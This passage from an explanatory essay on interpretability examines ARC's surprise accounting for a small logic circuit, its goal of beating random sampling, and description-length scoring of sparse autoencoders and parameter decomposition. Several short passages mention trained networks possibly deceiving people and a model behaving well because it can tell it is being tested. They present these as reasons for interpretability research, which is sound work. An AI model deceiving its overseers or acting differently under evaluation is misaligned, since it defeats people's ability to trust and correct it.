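Only xx′ and yy′ contribute, since the other products average zero. If each averages r, the result is r/2, so the correlation halves at every layer and reaches −1/8 at the final gate. Both inputs to that gate are FALSE with probability (1 − 1/8)/4, or 0.21875, so the OR outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. The surprise is 0.356 bits per output and 91.17 bits across all outputs, which brings the total to 107.17 bits with the explanation included. The 15 extra bits of explanation reduce the surprise by barely more than 15 bits.

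The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half by De Morgan's laws, under which "not (a and b)" means the same as "not a, or not b". A statement or its negation is always true, so the output adds 0 bits and the total is 23.

Unlike the two partial explanations, this one amounts to a proof. ARC does not expect the best explanation always to be a proof. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input, ARC expects that no explanation will do better than treating the output as random.

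### Where the 23 bits come from

ARC chose the top half of the circuit at random, with one coin toss for each of its 7 gates and 14 gate inputs. It then copied that half, negated the copy using De Morgan's laws, and joined the halves with an OR. Copying fixed 21 choices in the bottom half that would otherwise have been random. The last two bits come from choosing an OR as the final gate and from treating its two inputs alike. A circuit chosen entirely at random would have all these features about once in 2^23 (8.4 million) attempts.

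ARC infers from this match that, in general, there is no reason to expect a better explanation when the total surprise equals the amount of selection that went into producing the phenomenon. It adds that a better one could still exist if the construction was accidentally redundant.

The construction is redundant. De Morgan's laws allow a NOT to move from a gate's output to its inputs if the gate also switches between AND and OR. Moving every NOT back to the circuit's inputs therefore leaves the circuit's behaviour unchanged. Each half then has only 8 places for a NOT and 7 gates, and in a random circuit each of these 15 features is still equally likely to take either value. The explanation now requires opposite settings at 8 pairs of inputs, opposite types at 7 pairs of gates, and a final OR, for a total of 16 bits.

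The other 7 bits described NOTs between the layers. These NOTs reflect how ARC copied the top half, but a circuit without those matching NOTs can still always output TRUE because one half negates the other. ARC's selection was therefore narrower than always outputting TRUE requires, so a total that matches the selection may still be too high.

### Lookup tables and minimum description length

A lookup table that records this circuit's output for each combination of inputs takes 256 bits. That is no fewer than having no explanation, and more than any of the explanations above. If a circuit instead stored the results of 256 coin tosses, a table of the results would almost certainly be close to the best explanation, because the tosses have no pattern that a shorter explanation could use.

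ARC compares its total to the Bayesian information criterion, but surprise accounting and minimum description length (MDL) score different things here. If the data are the 256 inputs and their outputs, MDL selects the shortest model that produces them, which is a circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. That model describes the outputs perfectly, but it does not explain why a circuit of 15 gates, none of which is constant, always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting keeps the given circuit fixed and scores explanations of its behavior.

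The example also assumes that someone has already checked the output for every input, which would be impossible for a large network. The score can still be useful when only some inputs have been tried. Suppose the first 37 inputs all give TRUE. The explanation that notices only the final OR then has a total of 16.4 bits, so the explanation based on negation, which still has a total of 16, is now the better one. Because that explanation is a proof, it also shows that the other 219 inputs give TRUE. A heuristic explanation of a network would give only an estimate for untried inputs, and an unnoticed connection could overturn that estimate.

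### Changing the reference class

Every total so far depends on a reference class, the set of circuits from which this one is assumed to be drawn. ARC assumes that each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and that each gate input has an even chance of having a NOT. We can't establish either assumption by looking at the circuit.

Suppose instead that the designer could have used six types of gate: AND, OR, XOR (which outputs TRUE when its inputs differ), and their negations NAND, NOR and XNOR. If all six are equally likely, identifying the final gate as an OR takes log2 6, or about 2.6 bits, instead of 1. The first partial explanation then has a total of 108.8 bits.

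The pattern of NOTs still takes 15 bits, but it no longer saves any. The six types form three pairs with opposite outputs, so for any inputs exactly three of the six output TRUE. A gate of unknown type therefore outputs TRUE half the time, whatever its inputs are. In the calculation above, its average output is 0 instead of (x + y)/2, and the correlation drops from −1 to 0 at the first layer. The final OR again outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, and the total is 2.6 + 15 + 106.2, or 123.8 bits.

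Pairing all the gates adds 2.6 bits for each of seven pairs and removes the remaining surprise, for a total of 35.7 bits. Moving the NOTs to the inputs reduces the total to 20.7 bits. Only AND, OR and XOR then remain as distinct types, so identifying each of the eight gates takes log2 3, or 1.6 bits, and the inputs take another 8 bits.

| Explanation | AND and OR only | Six types of gate |
|---|---|---|
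| None | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| Final gate is an OR | 107.25 | 108.8 |
| Final OR and pattern of NOTs | 107.17 | 123.8 |
| Pattern of all gates | 23 | 35.7 |
| Pattern of all gates, after moving the NOTs | 16 | 20.7 |

The explanations that account for every output have the lowest totals in both classes, by more than 70 bits. The two partial explanations rank in a different order in each class, which matters for the automated search that ARC hopes to run, because gradient descent proceeds by small improvements. In the first class, adding the pattern of NOTs lowers the total by 0.08 bits, and adding the pattern of gates then lowers it by another 84. In the second class, adding the pattern of NOTs raises the total by 15 bits, so a search that took the same steps and accepted only improvements would stop at the explanation that uses only the final OR.

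The accounting also relies on choices already made in the drawing of the circuit. It includes no bits for matching gates in the top half to gates in the bottom half, because the layout makes the pairing obvious. Picking this pairing from all 5,040 ways of matching seven gates with seven would add 12.3 bits, which is not enough to change which explanation scores best. The circuit is also already divided into gates with known functions. The weights of a neural network have no such labels, so someone has to decide what counts as a part before counting coincidences between parts.

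A reference class can also already include the regularity to be explained. If it consists only of circuits made by ARC's recipe, all of which always output TRUE, the phenomenon takes 0 bits to describe without an explanation, and no explanation can improve on that. The same is true for the ornithologist whose code for ravens already accounted for their being black.

### What the baseline may calculate

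Even in ARC's original class, 256 bits greatly overstates how unusual the circuit is. The figure counts each of the 256 outputs as an independent coin toss, but the same 15 gates produce all of them. The share of circuits in the class that always output TRUE is easy to calculate.

Such a circuit must end in an OR, and its bottom half must be TRUE whenever its top half is FALSE, so the negation of the top half must imply the bottom half. Let p be the chance that one random tree of gates implies another on the same inputs.

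- If both trees end in an AND, or both in an OR, both branches of the first must imply the matching branches of the second. The chance is p².
- If the first ends in an AND and the second in an OR, one matching branch is enough. The chance is 2p − p².
- If the first ends in an OR and the second in an AND, the first cannot imply the second.

A single input implies its counterpart with probability p = 1/2. Each layer turns p into (p² + 2p)/4, averaged over the four equally likely combinations, so three layers reduce it to 0.098. Half of all final gates are ORs, so about one circuit in 20 always outputs TRUE. For someone who knows this, a circuit that always outputs TRUE carries 4.3 bits of surprise, fewer bits than any explanation in the table.

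The same holds for any phenomenon and any reference class. With exact probabilities, the two parts of the score add up to

log2(1/P(explanation holds and phenomenon occurs)).

The total can never be less than log2(1/P(phenomenon occurs)), because two things together are never more probable than one of them alone. An explanation can therefore lower the total only for someone who relies on a default estimate instead of calculating the exact probability. Like epiplexity, the score depends on how much calculation an observer does.

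The probability that such a circuit always outputs TRUE can be calculated in a few lines. The answer with the lowest total is then "one circuit in 20 does this", which doesn't explain why this circuit does. To exclude that answer, surprise accounting would need a rule about which calculations the unexplained baseline may include. The problem may seldom arise in practice, because nobody could calculate such a probability for a large network.

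### Attempts to do without a reference class

ARC has not found a principled way to choose the class. Christiano and colleagues studied a related problem, in which an estimator's errors should average to zero over some distribution of mathematical expressions. They call the choice of distribution "seemingly arbitrary" and say their goal is a method that does not need one.

Christiano and colleagues also ran into trouble after fixing a distribution. One test case was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, you pick an entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them together, and add up the products for all possible picks. This is very slow for large tables, but there are quick estimates based on the row totals, the column totals or the total of the whole table. Linear regression combines these three into an estimate whose errors average to zero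 over random tables. But for a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight 0s, where the permanent is 0, the combined estimate is negative, even though a table without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-table estimate avoids negative values for such tables, but its errors don't average to zero. Christiano and colleagues concluded that average accuracy was the wrong requirement, but had no replacement they were satisfied with.

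Christiano and colleagues discuss surprise accounting as a possible remedy for cherry-picked arguments. Suppose an argument about a long sum calculates all the positive terms but none of the negative ones. An estimator that relies on this argument will produce a value that is far too high. If the score penalises every calculation in an argument, a short argument about the whole sum will tend to score better than a long list of selected terms. Christiano and colleagues note that this would help people search for good arguments, but a bad argument could still mislead the estimator.

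### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

The circuit's gates fully determine its output. A language model, trained to continue text, also reflects the world that the text describes. If it continues "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in American politics and can't be found by studying the model's weights. An explanation of the model has to state this regularity without giving a reason for it.

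If an explanation can include brute facts, it is hard to say which ones to allow. Testers might observe, for example, that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. If an explanation could simply state this regularity, nobody would learn whether the model behaves well because of its aims or because it can tell that it is being tested.

Counting bits is a partial answer, since every brute fact adds to the total. It is a simple fact about text that "Obama" follows "Barack". "This model behaves well" is a fact about the model, and stating it without referring to the model could take about as many bits as the model itself. But surprise accounting takes the network as given, as it did the circuit, so anyone who can refer to the network can state the fact in a few words. The answer therefore works only if brute facts must describe the data without mentioning the model.

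An explanation with a low total surprise can also misdescribe the network. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. A theory of gravity would cover both, and with enough such facts it would shorten the explanation. But if the model contains no theory of gravity, someone searching for the lowest total would end up rediscovering physics, and the resulting explanation would be wrong about what produces the model's answers.

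ARC's recent work responds by treating data and network differently. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer is willing to learn about the data from samples, since only observation can show how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. He is not willing to learn about the network this way, because training has adjusted its weights to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them, whereas nobody has optimised the natural world like that. So an explanation may take "Obama" and the falling apples from the data, but it must derive what the network does with them from the weights.

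This division needs a prior over what the data could be like, which is another representation choice. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the problem in concrete terms. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by its executive director, lists separating facts about the environment from the workings of the network among ARC's most ambitious goals.

### Competing with random sampling

Since 2025 ARC has judged its methods mainly by a different test. Researchers usually estimate a network's average behavior by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating the same average from the network's structure, at least as accurately and with no more computation.

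The advantage would be greatest for rare events. Suppose a program flags a network's output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Catastrophes then occur for one input in 10^18, so finding one by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the three estimates.

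ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. It says that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every network of that type a short explanation, such that the estimator's average squared error is no larger than

(variance of the network's output)/N

when it uses about as much computation as N runs of the network. "Short" means that the explanation is at most a fixed multiple of the network's own length. Length is now only a limit, and the size of the error decides whether an explanation is good enough.

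The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Suppose the default estimate is that a network with n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, and running the network on 100 inputs gives 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, because it would count those 100 outputs as 1 and keep the default of 0 for the rest, having no structural reason to think they are similar. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the output is always 1, like the one for the circuit.

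An explanation does not have to account for everything. ARC describes a circuit with 100 inputs that outputs TRUE 49% of the time, where a simple estimate would give 50%. Perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give TRUE. The explanation then states that the other 90 inputs have no effect, and the estimator tries the 1,024 combinations itself. A two-part description separates a rule from its remainder in the same way, but it uses bits to list the remainder instead of computing it.

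The first version of the conjecture had a loophole, because the explanation could just state the network's average output. This is the same trick as giving the observed ravens the codeword "1". ARC closed the loophole by giving the network a second input that sets the question and requiring good estimates on average over random questions, since a single explanation is too short to contain all the answers.

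*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) made clear progress on networks with random weights. Each layer in these networks multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a nonlinear function. The method starts from the known distribution of the network's inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the approximate averages, variances and higher-order statistics of the values inside, without running any input through the network.

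For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more accurate than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100. Its advantage increased as the events became rarer. Wu and colleagues also proved that the method's running time grows more slowly than sampling's by a factor equal to the network's width, for a fixed number of layers, sufficiently small target errors and certain nonlinear functions.

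These results still rely on a reference class, because the errors are averages over networks whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution. The default assumptions are usually close to correct for such networks. Training produces weights that would be extraordinarily unlikely under that distribution, so explaining a trained network requires identifying what makes it unusual.

Winer's best guess in the post for ARC is that such explanations will resemble a time-limited version of sophistication, the structural part of a shortest two-part description. Unusual weights may be typical members of some other set, which the explanation would specify. This set would serve as the reference class and add to the explanation's length, so people would not have to agree on a reference class beforehand. The length would still depend on the description language.

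His example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. It has a very short description, because the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it. But using that description would mean repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests giving the estimator a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. He says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

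Finding the explanation may be harder than stating it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast algorithm can learn anything from its code that it couldn't learn by running it. If a network's structure were hidden that well in its weights, it could not feasibly be found by studying the finished network. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms. ARC conjectures that this need not take much more computation than training itself.

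*Returning to ARC* describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which ARC's executive director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

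## Sparse autoencoders scored by description length

Unlike ARC's circuit, a neural network does not come divided into labelled parts, and its individual units often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers look for better parts with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's activations (the numbers its units compute for a given input) as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It is like a crosscoder, but usually covers a single layer.

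Each feature is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. An encoder gives every feature a value, which is zero for nearly all of them. A decoder multiplies each feature by its value and adds up the results to reconstruct the activations. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) would expect the active (nonzero) features to stand for concepts such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" when a language model reads "Canada". Researchers train the autoencoder to keep both the reconstruction error and the number of active features small. They call the average number of active features L0.

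Rewarding sparsity alone favours ever larger dictionaries. If four features often occur together, a new feature equal to their sum can replace them, reducing the number of active features from four to one. This works for any combination, so the dictionary can keep growing until every data point has its own entry. One active feature then reconstructs each data point perfectly, but the dictionary is just a list of the data.

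### Sending activations to a receiver

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose minimising description length instead of L0. They imagine a sender transmitting a network's activations for many inputs. The sender transmits the decoder once, then transmits which features are active and their values for each input. This is a two-part description with the decoder as the rule.

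If L0 features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each value takes B bits, the description of one input takes at most about

L0 × (B + log2 D)

bits, where log2 D is the number of bits needed to identify one feature. The formula leaves out the decoder because the sender transmits it only once, so its share per input shrinks as the data grow.

The formula also omits the reconstruction error. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead set a tolerance ε and, among autoencoders whose loss is below it, choose the one with the shortest description. The loss can be the squared error or how much worse the network's predictions become when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

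They add a requirement that does not come from compression, which they call independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of active features z1, z2 and so on, then

e(z) ≈ e(z1) + e(z2) + ...

For example, someone who understands "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" separately also understands "big blue bouncy ball". Without this property, people would have to learn how features interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs. The requirement excludes decoders that combine features in complicated ways, even if they would compress the activations further. It also restricts the code, because the description length of a set of features has to equal the sum of the individual features' description lengths.

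### Width and precision

Suppose three autoencoders reconstruct the same activations equally well, but the wider ones need fewer active features. The last three columns give the description length per input for different numbers of bits per value.

| Dictionary size | Active features | 0 bits per value | 7 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 20 | 200 | 340 | 840 |
| 16,384 | 15 | 210 | 315 | 690 |
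| 1,048,576 | 13 | 260 | 351 | 676 |

At 7 bits per value, the middle dictionary gives the shortest description. The largest has two fewer active features, but identifying each one takes 20 bits instead of 14, so its description is 36 bits longer. Minimising L0 would have selected the largest.

The best dictionary width depends on the precision of the values. At 32 bits, values make up most of the description, so the largest dictionary is best because it needs the fewest of them. At 0 bits, when a feature can only be on or off, the smallest dictionary is best. The middle one is best between 2 and 25 bits.

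The code for the features also affects the comparison. The formula identifies features one at a time, which uses bits to encode an order the receiver doesn't need. At 7 bits per value, sending them as an unordered set, as with the three white ravens, changes the totals to 279, 275 and 318 bits. The middle dictionary's lead over the smallest falls from 25 bits to 4, and at 6 bits per value the smallest would have the lowest total.

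Ayonrinde and colleagues set the precision by rounding the values more and more coarsely until the loss reaches the tolerance. The tolerance therefore also affects the precision, which in turn affects the best width.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried the extreme case of features that are only on or off, because they were concerned that information was hidden in the exact values of ordinary autoencoders' features. For instance, high values of one feature in a small language model occurred inside documentation in Python code, while low values occurred in all sorts of text.

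Quirke and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then test how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. On-off features scored better on average, although their reconstructions damaged the original model's predictions more. Some on-off features were active very often and had no clear meaning, including one that was active on over half of all tokens. When features were weighted by how often they were active, ordinary features scored slightly better. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once hidden in low values had moved into these frequent features. If so, removing the bits for values shortens the description without making it easier to understand as a whole.

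### Results for GPT-2 and handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues first applied the formula to a published autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2, an early language model with 768 activations per token at each layer. They compared the autoencoder with sending the activations directly and with using a dictionary that has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens.

| Representation | Dictionary size | Active features | Bits per token |
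|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| Activations sent directly | none | 768 values | 5,376 |
| One entry per possible sequence | 50,257^128 | 1 | 13,993 |

The last figure, 13,993 bits, does not follow from the formula. It is seven times the 1,999 bits needed to identify one of 50,257^128 entries. Adding 7 bits for the value instead of multiplying by 7 gives 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the autoencoder's description.

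Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations and the other two methods lose nothing. If the activations were independent draws from a normal distribution, describing them with 7% of the variance lost would take at least ½ log2(1/0.07), or 1.9, bits each. The total would be 1,473 bits, close to the autoencoder's 1,405. Better codes might shorten either description, but most of the autoencoder's apparent saving could come from being allowed to lose some of the variance.

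Ayonrinde and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with different widths and values of L0 on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Blier and Ollivier also used. The autoencoders reconstructed the images themselves, not a network's activations. To compare them at the same error, the researchers kept only those with a mean squared error of about 0.0150 on test images. They rounded the feature values to about 5 bits, which changed the error by only about 0.0001. They then measured how often each feature took each rounded value, calculated the average code length from these frequencies, and chose the autoencoder with the lowest total code length.

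Narrow dictionaries with many active features gave long descriptions because the value of each active feature had to be encoded, and their features looked like dots or small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries had few active features but needed many bits to identify them, and their features looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

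Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, so the result supports the criterion. But it comes from one simple dataset, and the claim that strokes are easier to interpret is based on how a sample of features looks. The experiment also does not show that the criterion would find useful concepts in a language model.

### Counting the dictionary

Leaving out the decoder is reasonable if the dictionary stays the same size as the data grow, but a dictionary with one entry per data point grows with them. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this problem in the GPT-2 comparison by giving the dictionary an entry for every possible sequence, nearly all of which would never occur. If the dictionary has entries only for the tokens sent, identifying one among a billion takes just 30 bits.

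The table below gives bits per token for the GPT-2 autoencoder and for a dictionary with one entry for each token sent. Each entry contains 768 numbers, so it takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits per number.

| Tokens sent | Autoencoder, without dictionary | With dictionary | One entry per token, without dictionary | With dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,405 | 14,845 | 20 | 5,396 |
| 1 million | 1,405 | 1,539 | 27 | 5,403 |
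| 1 billion | 1,405 | 1,405 | 37 | 5,413 |

If the formula doesn't count the dictionary's bits, the list of data points it was meant to rule out scores better than the autoencoder by a factor of almost 40, even for a billion tokens. With those bits counted, the list takes slightly more bits than sending the activations directly, while the autoencoder takes fewer once there are more than about 34,000 tokens.

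Testing on new data, as in the MNIST experiment, is another safeguard. A stored activation will seldom match a new one closely, so the list's error would probably exceed a strict tolerance. But this safeguard comes from how Ayonrinde and colleagues measure error, not from the number of bits.

Leaving out the bits needed to describe the dictionary makes little difference for ordinary dictionaries and large datasets. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary would add only 0.13 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens, while the longer indices would add 65 bits per token if L0 stayed the same. The omission matters more for MNIST, which has only 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. At 5 bits per number, every thousand features would add about 65 bits per image, as much as four or five active features. Including the dictionary could therefore favour a narrower one than Ayonrinde and colleagues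 selected.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) does include a penalty for the dictionary. It minimises

‖X − DR‖² + λ × (sum of all |r|) + (sum over features of the largest |r|),

where X is the data, D is now the dictionary itself, R contains the features' values r, and λ is an adjustable weight. The paper interprets the three terms as the lengths of the errors, the values and the dictionary. A feature that no data point uses adds nothing to the last term. But the penalty depends on the feature's largest value, not on how many bits it takes to write the feature down, and someone still has to choose λ.

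### Splitting and nesting features

When researchers train wider autoencoders, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. Some of these distinctions are useful, but Ayonrinde and colleagues mention a case where dozens of features represented the letter "P" in different contexts. They argue that description length can limit such splitting.

In one example, two on-off features A and B can occur separately or together. One dictionary has an entry for each feature. The other has three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together, so no more than one is ever active. The second dictionary always has the lower L0, but it doesn't always give the shorter description.

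Suppose A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together in 1%, and the two-entry dictionary takes 0.938 bits per input, compared with 0.954 for the split dictionary. If they occur together in 5%, the two-entry dictionary still takes 0.938 bits, but the split dictionary takes only 0.859. A separate feature for a combination therefore shortens the description only when the combination is common enough.

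This rule depends on encoding each feature separately. A code that used the relations between features would take 0.938 bits in the first case and 0.848 in the second with either dictionary, because both dictionaries convey the same information. Compression alone would then give no reason to split a feature or keep it whole. The preference comes from requiring that people be able to understand each feature by itself.

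Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider concepts that contain others, such as "animal" and "bird". A standard autoencoder might learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never active together. A decoder arranged as a tree could instead use one feature for whether there is an animal and, only if there is, a second for whether it is a bird. If half the inputs mention an animal and half of those are birds, the separate features take 1.62 bits per input and the tree takes 1.5. The tree has a higher L0, 0.75 instead of 0.5, so selecting for sparsity would favor the separate features. They count a tree as compatible with independent additivity because people can understand each tree without reference to the others, so the unit that people understand separately can be a whole tree instead of a single feature.

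### A short description with the wrong features

A dictionary can do well on both length and error while mixing the concepts it is supposed to separate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with artificial data made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder limited to 5 active features learned mixtures of the true features and had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. In a smaller test, they started from the correct dictionary but set L0, the number of active features, slightly too low, and training moved the autoencoder away from the correct features.

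Description length can lead to the same mistake if the tolerance is too loose. At a tolerance of 3, with 7 bits per value, the mixed dictionary qualifies and takes 63 bits per input, so it scores better than the correct dictionary with 11 active features, which takes 139. A tolerance below 2.73 would exclude this mixed dictionary, but the true features of a real network are unknown, so nobody can check which tolerance is strict enough.

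Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that description length cannot be used to choose L0 for a given width, because the comparison requires autoencoders with nearly equal errors, and changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error. If the error only has to stay below a limit, the formula selects the lowest L0 that meets that limit.

They propose measuring how much the dictionary's entries overlap, because mixed features tend to share components. For autoencoders with 32,768 features on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Autoencoders near that value were also best at detecting labelled concepts from a few features. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100. Halving L0 from 200 to 100 would halve the description from 4,400 bits to 2,200 at 7 bits per value, so the lower L0 would score better under the formula if the tolerance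 allowed it. In one of the Gemma tests, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so it was better at ruling out values that were far too low than at finding the best one.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, explain why it can be efficient for a feature to mix concepts. They use the sender-and-receiver picture and don't count the autoencoder's parameters as part of the message. They measure the message's length by L0, the number of active features, which ranks autoencoders in the same order as the bit formula when width and precision are fixed. They prove that requiring each feature to match a single concept can never reduce the lowest achievable L0 at a given error. Whenever the best autoencoder under a limit on L0 mixes concepts, one that keeps them separate needs more active features to reach the same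 error.

For example, suppose that out of 100 inputs, 40 contain concepts A and B, 5 contain only A, 5 contain only B, and 50 contain neither. Each missing concept adds 1 to the squared error. A feature for A alone is active in 45 inputs and leaves an average error of 0.45. A feature for A and B together is active in only 40 inputs and leaves an error of 0.1. Getting the error that low with separate features requires one for A and one for B, which raises L0 from 0.4 to 0.9.

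Concepts that often occur together are therefore likely to share a feature, whether or not the network represents them as one concept. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that description length and error are not enough, and add a third measure of how much features mix concepts. Calculating it exactly requires knowing the true concepts, so they tested existing substitutes on autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2. None of the widely used ones clearly behaved as such a measure should.

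### Describing the network and its data together

Before these proposals, researchers had debated whether sparse autoencoders shorten descriptions. In *Sparsify*, a research agenda published in April 2024, Lee Sharkey argued that interpretability should look for the best trade-off between a description's accuracy and its length. A list of all of a network's weights would be accurate but too long to be satisfying. He claimed that penalising active features optimises for shorter descriptions, but conceded that there was no formal justification for expecting sparsity to produce short descriptions that people can understand.

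A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where the agenda appeared, objected that an autoencoder adds features and increases the error, so it is hard to see what becomes shorter. The GPT-2 autoencoder supports this objection if length means the disk space the parameters take up. Its encoder and decoder contain about 38 million numbers for a single layer, almost a third as many as the 124 million weights in all of the smallest GPT-2. The commenter added that anyone willing to accept a large error could get a shorter description by training a smaller network.

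Sharkey replied that the thing to compress is the network together with its dataset, which is much larger than the network alone. A full description of the two would record how every input interacts with every weight. By this measure, a smaller network that performs as well is no easier to describe, because it presumably does the same things with fewer weights. A dictionary with one feature per data point is a poor description because it grows in proportion to the data. When features recur in new combinations, the description can grow more slowly.

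Another participant questioned whether the pair is so much larger, since language models typically train on only about 20 tokens per weight. Sharkey answered that the sizes multiply. A network with a billion weights and 20 billion training tokens has 2 × 10^19 weight-token combinations. His answer is close to Gross's view that an explanation should compress the record of running the network on every input.

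The first commenter then asked for a definition of the description length of an explanation. Sharkey said he had no good formal one. He also replaced the word "explanation" with "description", because an explanation must state what the parts mean as well as list them. The commenter still doubted that people had even a good intuitive idea of what counts as a "part", when a part is "active" or how to "compress" the resulting list. He or she also suspected that much depended on which parts were allowed. Someone else suggested using formal proofs, whose length is well defined.

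Another commenter doubted that any full explanation could be short in absolute terms. A 10-terabyte network might need a manual of about 10 terabytes, or perhaps a hundredth of that if the manual could rely on human concepts. Sharkey accepted the estimate but said many uses would require much less. Detecting deception, for instance, might involve explaining only a tiny part of the network.

The formula that Sharkey later published with Ayonrinde and Pearce supplies some of the requested definition. A part is a dictionary entry, it is active when its value is not zero, and the code determines the number of bits. But the description covers only the activations at one layer, not the network and its data together. It leaves out how the weights compute those activations from the previous layer, so a receiver who had decoded every message about layer 8 of GPT-2 still could not run the network on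 a new sentence.

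## Parameter decomposition: which description should be short

Parameter decomposition describes a network's weights, which a sparse autoencoder leaves out. It splits them into components that add up to the original weights. If only a few components matter for a given input, a short list of them identifies the weights the network used for that input.

### Splitting the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest of three versions of the method. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) was designed to minimise "mechanistic description length". Each of its components was as large as the whole network, so 100 components took 100 times the memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) used much smaller components. Researchers tested both mainly on toy networks. Bushnaq and colleagues used the 2026 version, adversarial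 parameter decomposition (VPD), to decompose an entire small language model.

VPD's pieces, called subcomponents, each consist of a column of numbers u and a row of numbers v. A subcomponent measures how well the incoming activations match v and adds that multiple of u to the output. A weight matrix W is then

W = u1v1 + u2v2 + ... + Δ,

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, a subcomponent has 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

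A second network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. A subcomponent with g = 1 has to be kept, but removing one with g = 0, wholly or partly, should not change the output. The output also should not change when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed, not just all of them.

Without this last requirement, someone could invent a separate component for each training input that gives the right output for that input and is marked as unimportant for all others. They could write this lookup table without looking inside the network. The requirement rules it out because switching on the components for other inputs would ruin the output.

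There are too many combinations to test them all, so the stochastic version sampled them at random. Bushnaq and colleagues found that an optimiser could pick combinations that made the reconstruction worse than random ones did. VPD therefore searches for such combinations during training.

### What the loss counts

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms. Most of them correspond to something in a two-part description.

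| Term | What it penalises | Counterpart in a description | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging removals found | What the list leaves unexplained, at worst | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random removals | What the list leaves unexplained, on average | 0.5 |
| Importance | The number of subcomponents in use | Length of the list for each token | 0.0002 |
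| Frequency | Using one subcomponent for many tokens | Precision of its numbers | 0.0001 |
| Weight difference | The size of Δ | Weights that no subcomponent covers | 10,000,000 |

The reconstruction terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In bits, this is the average extra code length from using the altered network's predictions to encode tokens drawn from the original network's predictions. The importance term sums g^p. As p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, this sum gets closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

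The frequency term rests on an argument about rounding. Writing a subcomponent's numbers with b bits each leaves an error proportional to 2^−b, and this error does damage every time the network uses the subcomponent. If the damage grows with the nth power of the error, keeping the total damage over s uses below a fixed limit requires about

b = (1/n) log2 s + constant

bits. When n is 2, this is the ½ log2 of the sample size that MDL charges for a coin's parameter. The term in the loss is roughly s log2(1 + s) for each subcomponent. One subcomponent with 1,000 uses adds about 9,970 before weighting, while two with 500 uses each add about 8,970 together. Splitting therefore helps if each half can do its job without the other.

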